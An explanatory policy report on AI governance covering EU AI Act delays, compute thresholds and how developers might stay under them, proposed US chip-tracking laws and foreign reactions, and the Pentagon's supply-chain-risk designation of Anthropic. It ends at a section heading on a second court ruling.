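Lawmakers moved faster on high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use, such as hiring or policing, rather than by compute. The duties for most of these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted the change on 16 June 2026 and the governments followed on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

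TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports the official reason for the delay, given by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, which was that standards and guidelines had to be ready before companies could comply. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The article also cites reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. The standards were missing, so the lobbying may only have hastened a delay that was already hard to avoid, but the delay would also fit the kind of capture that weakens rules.

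The Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent from December 2026 (Pala 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). It left the existing duties for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Omnibus therefore delayed the rules that rely on judgements about how AI is used, but not those that rely on a compute threshold. This was probably because one office can supervise a few large developers without waiting for 27 governments to appoint authorities or for standards that suit every industry.

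### Why compute thresholds age

A fixed threshold covers more models as developers spend more compute, and misses more capable ones as they learn to use compute better.

In July 2024 Hooker complained that the thresholds would affect almost nobody, since only a handful of models had reached 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, lists 33 models released or announced by mid-2025, including two it estimates at above 10^26, and 22 more that might qualify. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one.

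These counts overstate the growth in the number of regulated companies, because the 33 models came from only 12 developers. One of the 12 is Mistral, a French company that competes with much larger American developers, so the EU's threshold already covers the kind of challenger that critics of entrenchment want to protect.

The counts are also rough. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the 33. Regulators should know more, because the Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But Ansari notes that no government has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report.

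More efficient training weakens the threshold by making models below it more capable, as the estimates that Barnett cites imply. Hooker found signs of this on a public leaderboard of language models, where the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years. Some of that rise may come from developers tuning their models for the tests.

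Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep thresholds but fix them. They examined four techniques that let a developer stay below a threshold. The table shows their estimates and how they interpret the two laws.

| Technique | Effect on training compute | US order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | About 15% extra compute can add measurable general ability | Unclear whether it counted | Probably counts |
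| Distillation and other reuse of earlier models | Up to about 10 times less for similar ability | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Expansion (adding untrained parts to a trained model) | 20–76% less | Unclear | Added compute probably counts, but the saving is ignored |
| More compute for each answer | About 100 times less, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times more | Not counted | Not counted |

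In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The tenfold saving in compute is an upper estimate. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute. Even that smaller saving would bring a model that needed 2 × 10^25 operations down to 8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. They suggest that regulators could cover any model distilled from one above the threshold, even if the developer never released the larger model.

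Compute used when a model runs is harder to regulate. A developer can let a model work on a question for longer, or have it generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used about 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer. They doubt that many developers would do this to avoid regulation, because each answer would cost about 1,000 times as much. If an ordinary answer cost a tenth of a cent (an invented figure), the better one would cost a dollar. That is too much for a free chatbot, but someone who wanted a single dangerous answer could easily afford it.

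*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from this technique level off, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more compute might waste most of it. It also explains that legislators can't simply add the compute used to run a model to the total, because whether the model crossed the threshold would then depend on how each customer used it, which the developer may not know when training ends.

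The proposed fixes conflict. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would exclude most of the models on Epoch AI's list, since only two of the 25 with numerical estimates exceed that level. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the EU threshold to 10^24 for distilled models. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with several measures of risk. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but developers could not be sure when starting a training run whether the model would be covered. It would also always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous.

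The Commission can amend the EU's training compute threshold, but experts disagree on whether it should go up or down, so the fact that it hasn't changed doesn't prove that it is locked in. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds as one tool among several. A threshold used only to decide which models deserve a closer look can be fairly inaccurate without doing much harm, but one used to decide who may train a model at all would need to be much more accurate.

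### Do rules harden with age?

The idea that regulation hardens comes largely from the American legal scholar Thomas McGarity. He argued in 1992 that court challenges, White House reviews and growing demands for analysis had "ossified" US rulemaking. Agencies avoided writing new rules, and also avoided updating old ones because each change meant repeating the whole process.

In 2012, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the US Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. Their 2010 study, which covered many agencies over a later period, also found that extra procedures did not usually stop agencies from issuing rules reasonably quickly.

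These studies measured how many rules agencies issued and how long each rule took. They are weaker evidence on whether agencies revise outdated rules, because an agency can issue new rules quickly and still neglect old ones. The Treasury neglected its threshold for cash reports more because of incentives than because of procedure. A compute threshold could be neglected in the same way if nobody inside the regulator gains from changing it.

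Legislators often use sunset clauses to force a review, with mixed results. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of the American states found that 36 had passed laws under which public agencies expire unless legislators renew them. About a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of staff time and led to few agencies being closed.

The US Patriot Act shows how a deadline can produce a vote without much scrutiny. In 2001 Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing a fifteenth, which the National Security Agency was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let that power lapse briefly and then narrowed it only after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013. Legislators could not review a use that most of the public didn't know about.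 A sunset clause in a chip-control law would work better if the operator also had to publish how it had used the control.

Expiry dates also give lobbyists repeated chances to influence a law. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks encourage interest groups to pay for access again at each renewal. AI developers are few, rich and well organised, so they would be well placed to weaken an AI law whenever it came up for renewal.

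The Omnibus partly resembled these renewals. The approaching deadline led EU lawmakers to act in eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act, but the change they agreed on most easily was to postpone the deadline.

### Laws, chips and standards

So far, governments have easily undone or delayed AI rules that exist only on paper. Chips already sold are harder to change, and technical standards can last even longer, as export-grade encryption did.

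The EU could soon provide a better test of this difference. Under the text that EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, regulators presume that a developer who follows an official European standard complies with the duties it covers. A developer who follows neither a standard nor an approved code of practice must show compliance another way. Most companies will probably follow the standards, and will train staff, buy software and sign contracts to match. Changing a standard after that would cost them money, and large firms that had already paid might defend the existing standard against newcomers. The high-risk rules were hard to apply without finished standards, and this also made them easy to postpone.

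The distinction between paper rules and hardware controls rests on very few cases. Only two of the rules discussed here are paper rules, and they aren't fully independent, because the US government that revoked its own order also pressed the EU to loosen its Act. There are no AI cases for hardware, since no government has yet had to withdraw a compulsory on-chip control. The evidence that such controls would be hard to remove comes from engineering analysis and other technologies.

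Some paper rules have also lasted, including China's registration duty for algorithms. The US order and the Chinese rules differ less in legal form than in what happened to the governments behind them, since the United States changed presidents and China's leadership stayed. A longer record covering more countries might show that political turnover ends early AI rules, and that a rule can become entrenched quickly without it.

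### Two readings of the record

Critics can reasonably say that both governments legislated too early. One adopted a threshold that no known model reached while the rule was in force, and the other imposed duties without standards for companies to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a stronger complaint. She thinks the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic, so Brussels has delayed a law that demands too much of high-risk systems without fixing it. If she is right, a law can be postponed quickly and still be subject to a kind of lock-in, because legislators can easily move a date but may be unable to agree on better rules.

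People who want durable controls can take the same events as a warning. The US reporting duty ended a month before the first known model that would have crossed its threshold, and developers could hardly plan around a rule that depended on the next election. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Amodei's September 2026 proposals, which included outside evaluators, asked for much that had been in EU law since August 2025. Supporters of early rules can cite this as evidence that the EU was early but not mistaken.

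The record supports lasting laws more than lasting hardware controls. The EU's duties for the largest models remained in place after a major revision of the AI Act, while a US reporting duty with a similar trigger ended after a change of president. If Congress had passed that duty as a statute, repealing it would have taken another act of Congress. Building the duty into chips would have made it even harder to remove, but it would also have denied voters a choice they had just made in an election.

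## How other countries have responded to US chip controls

Critics predict that US chip controls will drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. The reactions of China and US allies since 2025 are a first test of that prediction.

### Hubs as weapons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the best-known version of this idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that international networks for money, information and goods tend to run through a few hubs, because new users join where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut an opponent off from it (the chokepoint effect).

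"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, uses SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, as one of its main examples. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding, which illustrates what the paper calls the panopticon effect. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure, which illustrates the chokepoint effect. With AI chips, a location check or a registry would work like a panopticon, and an export ban or chip licence like a chokepoint. American export rules can also cover chips made abroad if American tools or software were used to make them.

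Farrell and Newman expected governments that feared this power to try to bypass the hub, but thought hubs were hard to replace. The history of SWIFT fits both. Russia launched its own payment messaging system in 2014 and China did so in 2015, yet SWIFT still dominates. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to help European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It handled one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

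Satellite export controls are a closer precedent for chip controls. In 1998 Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles (ITAR). A former congressman who voted for the change argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that it led foreign manufacturers to develop "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. He now opposes the chip bills for the same reason. But avoiding American parts was harder than the label implied. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer of these satellites, said American suppliers had wrongly told it that some components were outside the rules. The United States relaxed the satellite rules in 2014.

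### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require American chip exporters to be able to tell whether their chips have been smuggled. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsored the House bill, introduced on 15 May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a verification mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose site inspections, location checks, or statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips.

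*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original and revised texts and finds the revised one slower. Rehman is a blogger who wants faster action and has no legal training.

| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Require reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
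| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms that officials find appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

Chips might therefore not need stronger mechanisms until four years after the law passed, if ever. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

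The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the American government only $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for ten extra staff. That figure does not include what exporters and their foreign customers would spend on the mechanisms.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June 2026, would add similar text to the House version of the annual defence bill. Under the amendment, nobody may read the section as directing Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

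CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the bill, overstates this clause by claiming that it explicitly forbids kill switches. A law may leave officials free to do things it does not direct them to do, and another provision preserves Commerce's other export powers. Under Huizenga's text, officials would also assess methods of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, which could include disabling them. The clause would still make it harder for officials to justify a kill switch under this Act.

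CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion. Yet Huizenga's text would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip, and compel companies to supply the information. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. Function creep often begins this way, and here a supporter has suggested a second use for the data before Congress has passed the law.

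None of these requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. Foreign buyers would also have little control over which countries were forbidden destinations, since the Commerce Department could add any country to those already under a US arms embargo.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that in November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include them in the final package. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little, so the kill-switch clause has probably survived, but nobody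 outside the talks could confirm it.

### Bans, rented chips and Nvidia's tracking tool

The other two bills concern sales more than tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, much as it can block arms sales. Eastland reports that the act would ban exports of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version with a permanent ban. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) bases the bill on the lead that the United States and its allies hold in that equipment.

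The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills in Congress would write export controls into law so that a later president could not trade them away. This is a serious argument for lasting controls, because the Trump administration has already made such a trade. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Foreign governments could reasonably conclude that Washington will use security controls for other purposes.

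Chinese AI developers have also avoided the bans by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. To comply, a cloud company in Malaysia will presumably have to check who its customers are, a duty in effect imposed by an American agency. Nvidia supports legislation that would give Commerce explicit authority for such rules, according to CBS News.

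On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. A year earlier, it had planned to make the location check an optional update, TRT World reported. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. In March 2026, its trade association had called tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Foster recalls that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them, though they never put this in writing, according to Infobae.

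Nvidia acted before any law required it to, while its chief executive faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. A supplier's sales terms therefore imposed a tracking duty on foreign cloud companies, and their own governments had no part in writing those terms. Farrell and Newman emphasised a government's legal authority over a hub, but here political pressure on the company that runs the hub seems to have been enough.

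Foster's planned licensing bill would go much further than the Chip Security Act, which would not let officials disable a smuggled chip. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January, and the kill-switch clause could not stop a later Congress from passing his bill.

### China and the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature. No law required tracking or shutdown functions at the time, and Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act for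 only eleven weeks.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and Nvidia soon told suppliers to stop production. H20 revenue fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

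Chinese officials had other reasons to discourage purchases. In July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster complained that the H20 was unsafe and neither advanced nor energy-efficient. In September the same regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. According to the Financial Times, officials had decided that Chinese chips were at least as good as those Nvidia could sell in China.

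Demand for the H200 gives a better idea of what the companies themselves wanted, because the chip is much more powerful than the H20. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* reports that by 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had received applications covering more than 3.44 million H200s and comparable AMD chips for China and had approved 879,868. The applications include re-exports and transfers within China, so they aren't a count of orders or deliveries. But this much interest nine months after the H20 dispute suggests that fear of backdoors had not deterred Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the American sales conditions and that Nvidia passed their suggestions on to officials.

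Lau and colleagues note that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Reuters had reported in January that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that H200s were not permitted, so Beijing was probably part of the reason. Some chips arrived later, and in October 2026 a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist. By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

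### Tracking, export bans and industrial policy

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before anyone proposed to track them. It created a state investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, a year before the Chip Security Act. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that local suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool purchases rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That rise probably owes more to the American bans of October 2022 and to subsidies than to location checks, which did not yet exist.

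The table sets out four Chinese decisions and the likely reasons for them.

| Chinese decision | Role of American tracking proposals | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Barring Micron, an American company, from supplying memory chips to key infrastructure, May 2023 | None | Retaliation for American export bans |
| Questioning Nvidia about the H20, July 2025 | The regulator cited them | Anger at the bans, support for Chinese chip makers |
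| Telling companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Not among the reported reasons | Confidence in Chinese chips |
| Excluding foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, November 2025 | None reported, and the ban covered all foreign makers | Industrial policy |

The Micron case shows that China's regulator was already using security reviews against American chips that nobody had proposed to track. Its concern about the H20 may still have been sincere, since US lawmakers were proposing to track chips. But the bans and industrial policy were also pushing China away from American chips, so distrust of tracking was probably a minor cause of what Chinese buyers did. The clearest effect of that distrust was to give officials a public reason for discouraging purchases.

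China is limited more by its capacity to make enough good chips at home than by a lack of demand for them. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But according to the Hindustan Times, only about 40 percent of the advanced chips that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes on older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many silicon wafers to produce the same number of working chips, and greater distrust of American suppliers would not reduce the number it needs.

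The effect of tracking alone should be easier to see in countries that can buy American chips freely. Nvidia's new policy will allow a comparison, because it requires some overseas cloud companies but not others to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. If the tracked companies start buying many more chips from other suppliers than the untracked ones, tracking would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because Nvidia has probably imposed the tool on the companies with the highest smuggling risk, and these may differ from the rest in other ways.

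### Allies and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained barred from buying them. Most other countries faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

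Ten EU members were in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also protested. Microsoft later warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers, though it had data centres in many of them and so had its own reasons to oppose the limits.

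The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allies' complaints may have contributed to the decision, but American chip companies had also lobbied against the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy. Because the rule ended so soon, it is unclear whether countries in the middle tier would have bought Chinese chips.

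Europeans objected to rationing because they wanted more American chips, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they would reject a chip that reports its location.

The Match Act has caused a different dispute with allies, because it would restrict what they sell. Since 2019 the Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, and in 2023 it extended the limits to some older ones. The Match Act would cover most of the remaining machines and give allies eight months to agree. The Netherlands and the European Commission oppose it, according to the Hindustan Times. One obvious reason is commercial interest, since China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

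Allies also care about who issues the licences, even when they agree with a control. In 2023 the US used its own rules to restrict sales of two older ASML machine models to some Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for them, taking over the decision from the US without loosening the restriction.

Congress has already softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let them do so with American permission, Eastland reports. An industry veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times article warned that a maintenance ban could push the machines towards a Chinese competitor, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the equipment apart. The Act's supporters reply that China uses these machines to make AI chips. A ban might both reduce China's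 chip output for several years and help a Chinese toolmaker develop replacements.

### Europe's efforts to depend less on American suppliers

European governments have invested in alternatives while continuing to buy American chips. The EU Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission's forecast was 11.7 percent. A separate project, DARE, started in 2025 with €240 million and is designing European processors for supercomputers and AI. Germany's JUPITER, inaugurated in September 2025 as Europe's fastest supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

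Europe relies on American cloud companies too. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European companies held about 15 percent. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

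That case probably did more than any chip proposal to make Europeans worry about a kill switch, though it involved ordinary software and sanctions law. Europe's efforts are therefore evidence of distrust of American power over technology in general. They began before Nvidia required anyone to use its tracking tool, so they don't show how Europeans respond to tracking.

In August 2025 the EU said that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade agreement. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent technology from leaking to countries of concern. European governments may accept fairly strict conditions when they think the alternative is fewer chips.

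### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Public opinion gives indirect support to the complaint that American control lacks legitimacy abroad. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, interviewing more than 28,000 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. A median of 55 percent trusted their own government, ranging from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India.

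Nine of the 25 countries are EU members, which probably raised the EU's score. The interviews also took place as President Trump's second term began, so the low figure for the United States may partly reflect opinions of him. A control designed to last for decades would need to keep foreign buyers' trust from one president to the next, and one survey can't show how much that trust varies.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 76 percent thought international laws should regulate AI. This suggests broad support for shared rules, but people often favour international cooperation in surveys without knowing what their own country would have to give up.

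Neither survey asked about chip tracking, and the public doesn't buy data-centre chips. A more useful survey would ask cloud companies and government buyers whether they would accept a chip with a location check, and how much cheaper it would have to be than one without.

### More chips in return for location checks

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checks could give other countries better access to American chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that without them, the United States must either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is likely or accept that many chips will disappear. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives similarly suggested that the checks could allow larger shipments to more international partners. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) added that supplying allies with computing builds goodwill.

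The logic is sound if location checks work. Suppose the United States is willing to lose 1,000 chips a year to smugglers in some country (all figures are invented). If 5 percent of the chips sold there are smuggled, it can allow sales of 20,000 a year. If the checks reduce that share to 1 percent, it can allow 100,000 without expecting more smuggling.

The value of checks depends on how much smuggling there is. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. That was the middle estimate from CNAS researchers, who thought the true number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. According to Infobae, Nvidia called the known diversion a drop in the ocean compared with China's existing computing capacity. Neither Nvidia nor the Act's supporters are neutral. Regular inventories would produce better figures than either side has now.

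Some buyers have accepted conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. These deals are good evidence that governments with money and few alternatives will agree to supervision. They are weaker evidence about countries that could build their own chips or that object to supervision on principle.

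Huizenga's 2026 text of the proposed law requires exporters to use the mechanisms but only asks Commerce to report any recommendations for more flexible export rules, so a country could accept tracking and get no more chips than before. Congress could make the exchange of tracking for chips more credible by writing the benefit into the law, for example by automatically raising the number of chips a country may buy after two years of successful checks.

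Huizenga's text also allows for the possibility that buyers will turn to other suppliers. Commerce would have to compare American and foreign chips every year, and could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and Commerce's other export powers could not solve the problem. Before doing so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The waiver would make the rule easier to withdraw if buyers left, although by then some may have committed to a competitor's chips and software.

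### Proposals for shared control

An international body could run the checks instead of the United States. Gomes proposes that chips attest to their state and use under a multilateral institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users where auditors can see what they do. He argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative drives people towards smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored systems. As evidence, he cites an American investigation of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Supporters of location checks can cite the same case, since checks might have exposed the network sooner.

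*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club of countries that would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with one another, and keep the necessary chips from countries that refused to join. Members would have a say in the rules, which answers part of the objection about legitimacy, but countries outside the club would still face a chokepoint, controlled by several governments. In July 2025, five days before its regulator summoned Nvidia, China proposed a different institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization.

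Shared oversight can be weak, as it was with SWIFT, the bank messaging network. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was using SWIFT's records, the European Parliament demanded safeguards. In 2010 it accepted an agreement that required Europol, the EU's police agency, to approve each US request. A year later Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved all of them. An international body for chips would need the right to refuse requests and enough information to judge them.

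The fear of being cut off needs a different remedy. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that comply with its inspections but lose their normal supply for reasons such as a political dispute. No country had drawn on the reserve by the end of 2025, so it is untested in a crisis. A reserve of AI chips would work less well because chips become outdated within a few years. If chips needed licences to run, an international body could instead hold enough signed licences to keep each member's data centres running for a year after new licences were refused. Members would still have to trust the chipmakers to honour those licences.

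## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In February 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials more typically apply that label to firms suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. For foreign buyers worried about chip licences, the case is the clearest recent evidence of how Washington might treat a company that defied it.

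### The dispute over contract terms

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms while it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

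That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as either too dangerous to buy or too important to do without. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

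The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and rent computing power to Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban, according to Mondaq.

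Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two separate laws the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Seven months earlier, China's regulator had similarly suspected Nvidia of holding a kill switch. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

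### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Lin (2026) delayed the order's effect for seven days, so the first relief came 34 days after the ban. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

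On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her main evidence was what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that its risk level rose as it became increasingly hostile in the press. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin thought it had failed to show this, partly because the contract limits had stood for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

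She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. A hearing could have corrected the memo's central mistake, the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By August the government no longer defended the claim.

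Section 3252, the law behind this designation, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

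### The ruling in Washington

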